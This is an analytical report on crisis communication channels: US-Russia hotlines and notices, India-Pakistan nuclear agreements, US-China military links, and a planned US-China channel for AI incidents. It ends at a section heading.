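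The centres handled some 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its part in that treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the secure line between the two presidents was not in use. But when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro the next day, the Pentagon said Russia had notified it shortly beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel. Peskov said the warning came 30 minutes before the launch. Russia probably did not have to give notice, since the 1988 agreement covers longer-range missiles, but it had an obvious interest in American radar crews knowing what the missile was.

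### A channel for hacking

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended these arrangements to computer networks, with three new channels. The two countries' technical teams would exchange data about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country's territory. Either government could send an urgent question about a hacking incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at any hour. If an incident became a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line built into the existing hotline system.

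The arrangement is the closest precedent for a channel about AI incidents. Officials probably liked it because most hacking incidents don't need a president's attention. A technical team can ask whether a server in Moscow belongs to a criminal, and duty officers can pass on something more serious without creating a political controversy. But within a year Russia had annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the joint commission under which officials had been meeting to discuss such threats.

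The best-known use came in 2016, after Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic Party and leaked its emails during the presidential election. The CIA's director first warned the head of Russia's security service by telephone in August, and Obama warned Putin in person in September. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, the administration sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to a 2017 *Washington Post* reconstruction, the message described malicious activity against election systems from servers in Russia and called such meddling unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it used the same channel to deny the accusations.

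The channel worked technically. Moscow received the message, understood it and answered, though slowly. But its builders designed it for two governments that both wanted to clear up a misunderstanding, and here there was none. Moscow knew far more about the operation than Washington did, and could learn from the message only how angry the Americans were.

It is unclear whether the anger had any effect. Obama said in December 2016 that he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he told Putin to stop, and no attack disrupted the voting machines on election day. But WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the vote, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Russia had planned anything worse. The correspondence is also secret. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2019 that Moscow had offered to publish the messages from October 2016 to January 2017 and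 that Washington had refused.

The two governments tried again in 2021, after gangs in Russia had shut down an American fuel pipeline and a large meat producer. White House and Kremlin officials held talks about ransomware, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil gang, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. These talks went better, perhaps because a government can arrest criminals without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. In April, six weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council said Washington had ended the talks and closed the channel.

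### What remains after New START

New START, which set the last limits on the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The hotline, the 1971 and 1972 agreements, the risk reduction centres and the 1988 launch notices did not lapse with it, because each has its own legal basis. At about the same time, the US military's European Command announced that the two countries would resume a high-level military dialogue they had broken off in late 2021. Most of what the centres' duty officers now send each other is secret, but they no longer exchange the New START notices that once made up much of their business. That could matter if staff who exchange messages every day are better prepared for an alarming one.

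Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Trump had called for a new deal that would include China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that Beijing has little reason to agree because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that the declaration was not binding. The summit has so far created no new mechanism, but China's foreign minister said officials from the three countries would stay in touch at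 working level, which is where officials wrote the useful agreements of the 1970s and 1980s.

### India and Pakistan agree on what not to bomb

In the early 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, writes that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to an attack by hitting nuclear sites in Mumbai. In 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed an agreement to that effect on 31 December 1988.

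The agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear sites has only three articles. Neither country may undertake, encourage or take part in any action "aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's sites. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Every 1 January each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. The lists are secret, and each country decides what to put on its own, so it can leave out a site it would rather hide, but that site is then not protected. There are no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause about regular contacts but gave it up, as India suspected it would become a way to introduce inspections.

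The exchange continued after the worst fighting between the two countries in decades. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that diplomats still handed over the lists in Islamabad and New Delhi on 1 January 2026. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

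It is less certain that the promise itself was kept. In a lecture on 25 August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's military chief during the fighting, said that an Indian weapon may have accidentally hit Kirana Hills, a site with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The weapon was a Harop, a drone that circles in search of a radar and then dives on it. The New Indian Express's *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) reports his explanation that the Harop found no radar near the air base at Sargodha and ran low on fuel. An accidental strike isn't "aimed at" the site it hits, so it would not break the agreement even if Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list.

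In May 2025, however, an Indian air marshal had told reporters that India had not hit Kirana Hills, though he may not have known. A retired Indian general, Dhruv Katoch, told IANS in *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) that the site was hit very accurately and that the United States became seriously concerned only afterwards. But the American secretary of state had been telephoning both governments since the first day. If Pakistani commanders had taken the hit for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, the careful wording of a 1988 treaty would have done little to reassure them.

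The agreement also leaves out much that matters to nuclear forces. It covers a base for aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs only if radioactive material is stored there. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found in its 2026 yearbook that India had struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and 1998, but Pakistan refused because its weaker army relies on the threat to such targets to deter an Indian invasion. Governments seem willing to put a target off limits when neither much wants to hit it, which may limit what states will promise about AI systems.

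Mehmood rates the agreement more highly. He argues that it has calmed fears of a surprise raid and presumably leads both armies to mark the coordinates as off-limits in their targeting systems. He finds no confirmed case of either side planning a deliberate attack on the other's nuclear sites since 1988. The nuclear specialist Toby Dalton thinks deterrence, not the agreement, explains that. The events of May 1998 support both views. Hours before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan believed that India and Israel were about to bomb its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by the agreement. Pakistan was worried enough to go to the United Nations and Washington as well, but the agreement gave India a specific promise to repeat.

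### The telephone call that ended the fighting

India and Pakistan have a separate hotline between the officers who run their military operations. According to the Pakistani news site Nukta, they also use it in quiet times, and in February 2021 it helped them renew a ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir, after which firing there fell sharply.

The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations did not prevent the fighting in May 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian head, said he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart just after the first Indian strikes on 7 May to explain them, but Pakistan brusquely refused and promised a severe response. On 10 May his counterpart called him at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 17:00. They spoke again on 12 May, after each side had accused the other of breaking the ceasefire.

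India and the United States disagree about who arranged the ceasefire, and national pride is at stake. Trump announced on 10 May that American mediation had secured it. Narendra Modi told him in June that the two armies had arranged it directly (Kapoor, 2025, *Modi to Trump*). The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that the United States played a major part, especially in the final hours, and that no other outsider was as effective. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, writes that the two sides reached the agreement over the hotline, after diplomacy involving Washington. Most likely, outside diplomacy helped both governments decide to stop fighting, and the hotline let two officers with the authority to order a ceasefire agree on when it would start.

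Even that last step was risky. Chauhan said that India wanted to strike last and that Sargodha remained a cleared target after Pakistan asked for talks, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). If both sides insist on striking last, a request for talks can prompt another round of strikes. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* says that Chauhan's account largely repeats the government's version and leaves important gaps.

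The hotline had failed in an earlier and simpler case. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Nobody died. India said nothing for two days and, as Pakistan complained, didn't use the hotline. The two countries had an agreement on announcing missile tests, but it covers only ballistic missiles. They had another on nuclear weapons accidents, but the BrahMos wasn't carrying a nuclear weapon. Neither agreement therefore covered the accident, although a hotline seems most obviously useful when an accident looks like an attack.

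### Can anyone show that a hotline worked?

Leaders mostly use hotlines in crises that they already want to end. The Indian and Pakistani officers had the same line on 7 May as on 10 May, but by 10 May Pakistan wanted to talk. This makes it very hard to tell from the historical record how much the hotlines themselves helped.

Comparing crises in which leaders used a hotline with those in which they didn't can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 crises. In 50 of them both leaders want a way out, and in the other 50 at least one doesn't. Leaders use the hotline in 40 crises of the first kind and 10 of the second. Suppose also that the hotline has no effect, so 90 per cent of the first kind and 50 per cent of the second end peacefully whether or not anybody calls. Then 41 of the 50 crises with a call end peacefully (36 plus 5), compared with 29 of the 50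 without one (9 plus 20). The success rate is higher with a call, at 82 per cent against 58 per cent, only because leaders use the hotline more often when both want a way out.

The bias can also make hotlines look worse than they are. If leaders save them for the most dangerous moments, their use will seem linked to disaster. Much of the evidence is also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology had to rely on public information for its *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) and asked readers to report any hotlines it had missed. Successful calls may be the most likely to stay secret, since nobody has a reason to publish the transcript when a crisis ends quietly.

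*The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (Egilsson, 2006) argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis. The hotline that Obama and Modi agreed on in 2015 fits this view, since the United States and India have never fought each other. The History channel's article finds no evidence that anyone ever used the Washington-Moscow hotline to avert a nuclear disaster, although the lack of evidence means less here than it usually would.

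A more informative test is whether a particular message gave the other side a fact it lacked, and whether that side then acted differently. Johnson's note about the *Liberty* meets the first condition. Kosygin passed it on, but nobody knows whether the Soviets would otherwise have misread the flight. The call of 10 May 2025 modestly meets both conditions because it gave two armies the same time to stop shooting, though American diplomats could probably have carried that message. Nobody can show that the 2016 warning passes the test. Launch notices plainly contain useful facts, but Washington and Moscow had tested missiles for decades before 1988 without starting a war, so the notices slightly reduce a risk that was already small.

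Miller answers all this well by describing a hotline as insurance. It costs almost nothing next to what a nuclear war would destroy, so even a tiny chance that it prevents one would justify it. That argument is enough to justify having a channel, but it doesn't help anyone choose between designs. It also depends on the channel doing no harm, and the threats of 1967 and the risk of deliberate deception put that in some doubt.

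### What the busiest channels have in common

Use is easier to measure than success, and the channels that governments have kept using through bad years tend to be those that also handle routine business. Duty officers at the risk reduction centres exchange notices whether or not anything is wrong, the two navies arranged to meet every year, and Indian and Pakistani diplomats exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January. Because contact is routine, a message through one of these channels doesn't signal panic, whereas a president's use of the hotline is itself a political gesture. That difference may explain why Peskov could describe the leaders' line as idle one day before the notification centre passed on a missile warning.

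It also has to be clear when a government must send a message. A government planning to launch a long-range missile must give notice 24 hours ahead, whether or not it considers the launch worrying. The 1971 agreement left that judgment to a government that had strong reasons to keep quiet, and the BrahMos accident fell outside the agreements altogether. A vague duty to report "serious" incidents would also make it easy for governments to stay silent.

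Governments seem much readier to send messages that admit nothing, such as notice of a missile test or a list of reactors. In the 2016 message about the election, Washington asked Moscow to accept blame for an operation that it was still running and intended to deny. The ransomware case fell between these, because Russia could arrest somebody else instead of accepting blame itself. An accident involving a private company's AI agents might resemble the ransomware case more than the election case, as long as the other government believes that the company acted alone.

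It also matters who receives a message. Ghai and his counterpart could order their armies to stop firing. In 1995, the people who received Norway's notice did not pass it to the radar crews, the only ones who needed it.

Agreements with these features tended to be used, but the features may not be the reason. Missile launches and warships are visible, and both sides lose if they misread them, so agreements about them would have been easier to keep than one about hacking, with or without these features. A radar operator can check a launch notice against the radar screen, but officials in Washington had no comparable way to check a Russian denial of hacking sent through the same centre.

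## Do the existing channels between Washington and Beijing work in a crisis?

Washington and Beijing have set up at least eight channels since 1998, but Chinese leaders have seldom used them during a crisis. They were slow to answer after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft in 2001, cut off most military talks in August 2022, and declined a call about a balloon in 2023. The channels have worked better outside crises. Officers from both countries meet regularly to discuss close encounters at sea, and the two militaries are negotiating another agreement on crisis communication.

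### What the channels are

| Channel | Start | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Any urgent matter |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| Defence telephone link | 2008, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and top commanders | Secure calls, including in a crisis |
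| Memorandum on notification | 2014 | The two defence ministries | Notice of major military activities |
| Memorandum on encounters | 2014 | Ships' captains and pilots | Rules for meeting safely at sea and in the air |
| Cybercrime hotline | 2016 | Law enforcement and security officials | Cybercrime and related matters |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | Meetings about how to communicate in a crisis |
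| Theatre commanders' talks | First call in 2024 | The American commander for the Pacific and the heads of China's regional commands | Military activity in the region |

Most of these arrangements are meetings, notices or rules of conduct. Only the two telephone lines for leaders and defence chiefs, and the cybercrime hotline, are mainly for reaching the other side at short notice. The 2014 memoranda are not legally binding.

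The defence telephone link is less like a hotline than its name suggests. The two militaries agreed on detailed rules for it in 2015, which are set out in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). The rules work like this:

1. The side that wants to talk sends a written request naming the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason, and a preferred and an alternative time. It should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it may ask for a call without any.
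2. The other side should answer in writing within 24 hours. The answer may be no.
3. If the person requested is unavailable in a crisis, either side may suggest someone else, including someone more junior.
4. The two sides should preferably complete an agreed call within 48 hours of the request. If the secure line isn't working, they should consider an ordinary one.

In the Arizona case, the Pentagon might request a call at four in the morning, an hour after the data centre failed. Beijing could wait until four the next morning to reply, hold the call a day after that, and still be on time. Because the procedure is voluntary, Beijing could also refuse the call.

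### Late answers, and none

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the wrong building by mistake. Bill Clinton tried to telephone the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, but Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The bombing is the closest case to an AI accident that looks like an attack. The Americans had a phone line they could use to explain what had happened, and Clinton had also apologised in public, so Jiang could learn their explanation without taking the call. But he had no reason to believe it, and many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate.

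On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. When the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to telephone the foreign ministry, it took 12 hours to answer him. The two militaries had signed a maritime agreement three years earlier to reduce the risk of such accidents, but it provides for meetings and does not set up a phone line. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, Haenle (2021) says that top-level intervention ended the dispute, and that the officials on working-level lines often lack the authority to negotiate.

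In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island and cancelled its talks with the Pentagon, including the maritime meetings and planned talks between theatre commanders. Neither the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the country's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

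A telephone call would probably not have prevented the exercises, because there was no misunderstanding. American officials later told Freeman and McFarland that each side believed it was fully entitled to do what it did. The silence was still dangerous, because Chinese missiles were landing in the waters around Taiwan while an American aircraft carrier was in the region. If a missile had gone astray, the two militaries would have had to restore contact before they could discuss it.

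On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, while Beijing called it a weather balloon that had drifted off course. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call on the defence telephone link, but China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere". The Americans had understood the link to be for this kind of event, but the 2015 rules allowed China to refuse.

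Beijing also had little to lose by refusing the call. The balloon was already in the sea, nobody had died, and neither government seemed about to attack the other. The episode is good evidence that Beijing doesn't feel obliged to answer, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought war might be imminent.

The dialogue stayed suspended for more than a year. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military communication in November 2023, and officers were discussing unsafe encounters again the following April (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). Later that month, Austin spoke with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

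### When someone did answer

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese commanders feared that Donald Trump might start a military crisis with China before the presidential election. Milley used the defence telephone link to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland count this as a success and give part of the credit to Track 2 contacts, which are unofficial meetings of people such as scholars and retired officers. These contacts had passed the Chinese worries on to the Pentagon. The call gave the Chinese side information it lacked, although nobody outside Beijing knows what China would have done without it.

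When Milley's call became public in 2021, critics accused him of going behind Trump's back, and Senator Marco Rubio demanded his dismissal. An American officer who remembers this may hesitate to make a similar call.

Haenle, who worked on China policy at the White House, describes another success. In 2009, after Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, direct talks with the Chinese military helped settle the matter. He counts it among many successes that stayed out of the headlines. Some failures are also little known. In 2016, the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. The two sides don't seem to have used the defence telephone link.

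### Why Beijing might not want a hotline

American warships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast, which Washington considers lawful and Beijing considers provocative. Many Chinese officials suspect that a hotline would make these patrols safer for the Americans and so encourage more of them. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. In 2021, after the Americans had been pressing for talks, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that Washington shouldn't claim to want a hotline while it kept building up its forces in the region. Haenle found that some Chinese scholars also think uncertainty about what China will do helps deter American commanders, so a channel that reduces it works against Chinese strategy.

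The worry is reasonable in principle. If a hotline made each clash a third less likely to escalate, but American patrols and the resulting clashes then increased by half, the overall risk of escalation would be unchanged, because 1.5 times two thirds is one. Beijing would also have to put up with the extra patrols. But there is little sign that refusing to talk has deterred American patrols. Two US cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait in late August 2022, a few weeks after China cut off the talks.

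Some Chinese experts do want better channels. Yang Yi, a retired admiral who once ran a strategic studies institute at China's National Defense University, argued that high-level military exchanges would build trust. Another scholar called the existing measures rudimentary compared with those Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War.

Chinese scholars also disagree that the Cold War is a good model. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the American and Soviet militaries were roughly balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts building retaliatory forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring anyone. But Haenle reported in 2021 that as Chinese generals and scholars became more confident that their missiles could destroy American ships, they increasingly favoured deterrence over dialogue.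 If weakness is the obstacle, China should instead become more willing to talk as its forces grow.

### Silence as leverage

Many Americans think Beijing withholds contact to get something in return. Chinese military writing offers some support for this. Freeman and McFarland describe published work by Chinese experts that treats a crisis as a chance to show resolve and improve China's bargaining position. The Chinese military's idea of "effective control" of a crisis includes escalating on purpose when that serves the country's goals. A hotline that calmed a crisis quickly would remove some of these opportunities.

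Beijing's handling of ordinary meetings fits this explanation. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin, the first break in the talks for a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 the Pentagon wanted to send its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, to Beijing. The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth’s China visit?* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that China would not approve the trip until Trump had decided on a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman wouldn't say whether the two were linked.

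A planned visit is much easier to withhold than an emergency call, because delaying it by a month is unlikely to get anyone killed. Beijing also keeps some contact going. The two militaries held their annual maritime meeting in the same month that Dong turned Austin down. Washington has let channels lapse too. The first Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019, and by Haenle's count, military exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year during that administration.

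### Who is allowed to pick up the telephone?

Chinese officers may also be silent because they have no permission to speak. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Freeman and McFarland write that orders travel down this system more easily than information travels up. Officials below the top have little authority to make decisions in a crisis, and those who speak to foreigners on their own initiative risk being accused of being under foreign influence. They therefore wait for the leadership to agree on a response, which can take days.

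Recent purges have probably made this worse. By May 2026, investigations had removed nearly all the commission's generals, leaving Zhang Shengmin as the only uniformed member, according to The Star. One source told the newspaper that a Pentagon visit would help the Americans find out who was now in charge of what. American officials who don't already know that will have trouble deciding whom to call in a crisis, and Chinese officers who have watched senior colleagues disappear have good reason to wait for instructions.

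Central control explains the 12-hour wait in 2001 quite well, but not the refusal in 2023 or the long suspension after Pelosi's visit, which were presumably decisions made at the top. Chinese leaders may have made those decisions because they suspected that hotlines encourage American patrols, or because they wanted leverage. The available evidence doesn't show which, and they may well have had both motives.

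Freeman and McFarland compare the 2020 call with the balloon incident and suggest that the two governments have different ideas of what counts as a crisis. Chinese leaders took the 2020 call when they thought an American attack might be coming and wanted to find out. They refused to talk in 1999, 2022 and 2023, when they saw the United States as the offender and probably expected to hear little but excuses.

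If this pattern holds, the channels will work better in some AI crises than in others. If American ships are off the Chinese coast and Beijing hears that an American cyberattack may be imminent, its leaders would have good reason to take a call. But if the data centre in Guizhou has already shut down and they believe Washington did it, the 1999 case suggests they might refuse one. In the Arizona case, the Americans need information, and Beijing, which may see the American warships as the real provocation, has less to gain by answering.

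### Could a different channel get a quicker answer?

Freeman and McFarland support a text-only hotline proposed by the risk analyst Christian Ruhl. Text would be easier to protect against damage in a war, and it would suit the Chinese system because no officer would have to improvise when talking to a foreigner. The system could also confirm that a message had arrived without requiring a formal reply. A junior official could then offer a little reassurance without committing the leadership.

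This would help with the delays that central control causes, but much less with a government that has decided to stay silent. In 2016, the ship acknowledged the radio messages about the underwater drone but did not otherwise answer them. Still, it would help an American president to know that Beijing had received a message.

They also want channels that Beijing would have less reason to cancel. In the 1950s, when the two governments didn't recognise each other and Dwight Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons, their diplomats began regular, low-profile talks that lasted until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. The talks were reportedly often shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland say they are credited with lowering the risk of war several times. A modern version might survive because cancelling it would make a poor political gesture. The two also recommend a non-partisan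 American coordinator who would stay in the job when presidents change, and more Track 2 meetings. (Both worked on China at the US Institute of Peace, a government-funded body that took part in such exchanges before it was shut down.)

### The unsigned memorandum

In early November 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said after meeting Dong in Malaysia that the two countries should set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. They would meet again to settle the details, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. Freeman and McFarland called this announcement a ritual, having seen the same sequence several times: the leaders' line followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, the defence telephone link a tense 2007, and the working group the quarrels of 2020. Beijing seems to value the negotiations as a way to repair relations, so its willingness to sign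 an agreement is weak evidence that it will use the channel in the next crisis.

The promise became more specific when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

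The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but it was only the fourth since 2020. In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), Chinese spokesman Chen Xi described the meeting as an in-depth exchange on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither government announced that the memorandum was finished.

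Negotiators were still working on the memorandum in mid-November and hoped to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks. If the report is right, the American side is at least partly responsible for the delay this time.

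The Shenzhen meeting ended without an announcement that the militaries had signed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after the meeting, lists the recent military contacts in detail and mentions no signing. In Shenzhen, Xi was still calling for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises.

The older maritime channel was running on schedule. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules on encounters, and chose topics for 2027. They had also met in Hawaii in May and in November 2025, and the Chinese embassy called the November 2025 talks productive (Daily Tribune, *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer*, 2025). Contacts between theatre commanders are less regular. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theatre Command would lead operations against Taiwan, took a delegation to a conference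 of defence chiefs in Canada that the US Pacific Command co-hosted. The delegation met American representatives there, but that doesn't show that either commander could reach the other during a blockade.

Analysts disagree about how much this activity matters. In June 2026, Magnier's *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties* reported concern that institutional channels were shrinking and that too much depended on two leaders getting along. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military talks looked like an attempt to make stability last. Both views can be right, since the new talks exist largely because Trump and Xi ordered them, and Beijing has stopped such talks before when relations worsened.

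### Do any of these channels cover cyber or AI?

None of the military channels is known to cover cyberattacks or AI explicitly. The maritime agreement and the 2014 rules on encounters deal with ships and aircraft. An uncrewed ship steered by AI might come up at the maritime meetings, but an AI agent that broke into a power company would not. The 2015 rules for the defence telephone link refer only to a "military crisis", not to cyber or AI. A defence minister could presumably still use the link to ask about a cyberattack, and the presidents can discuss anything on their own link.

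The cybercrime hotline comes closest to a channel for cyber crises, but it covers cybercrime and related matters and connects to the police, which makes it awkward for reporting an operation by the other country's armed forces. Haenle wrote in 2021, five years after the hotline began, that the two countries still had no way to reduce uncertainty in cyberspace or outer space.

It isn't clear whether the new memorandum will fill the gap. Its text isn't public, and official accounts of the November working group don't mention cyber or AI. The September announcements listed the military memorandum and the channel for AI incidents as separate items. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military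 decisions that use AI. That principle covers how each side uses its own systems and doesn't give them a way to contact each other in a crisis.

Separate channels could cause trouble in a case like the one in Arizona, where nobody yet knows whether the cause is a broken pump, a criminal, a Chinese officer or a runaway AI agent. American officials calling to find out the cause would first have to guess it in order to choose between the military link, the cybercrime hotline and the AI channel. Beijing could then object that they had called the wrong office. It made a similar objection in 2021, when Austin tried three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Chinese media accused him of breaching protocol because he hadn't asked for the defence minister.

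## What is the US-China channel for AI incidents, and what would make it useful?

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but have not yet opened it. Each government announced the agreement in one sentence at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Neither has publicly explained what counts as an AI incident, who would answer a message, or how soon. If the channel opens, it will be the first line between Washington and Beijing dedicated to AI. Its value will depend on details officials still have to settle, and especially on whether each side can send facts the other can check.

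### From Geneva to the White House

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

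In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new dialogue, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It stated a principle but included no verification procedure or hotline. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society blames this mainly on how the American side had staffed them.

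The new Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled a powerful model called Mythos. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the model alarmed both governments, and officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like the ones it has in many other fields.

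At the Beijing summit, the US and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve. An essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

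Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side when the AI talks resumed. China's commerce ministry later said that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times. Responsibility for the subject thus moved from the diplomats and security officials who had handled it in Geneva to trade negotiators. This has some advantages, because the trade negotiators meet often and both presidents care about the results. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks, and neither a treasury nor a commerce ministry is an obvious place to call if a data centre goes offline in the middle of the night.

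On 20 September, days before Xi arrived, Bessent proposed a channel for warnings about AI incidents. As the summit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results that night.

### One sentence, two versions

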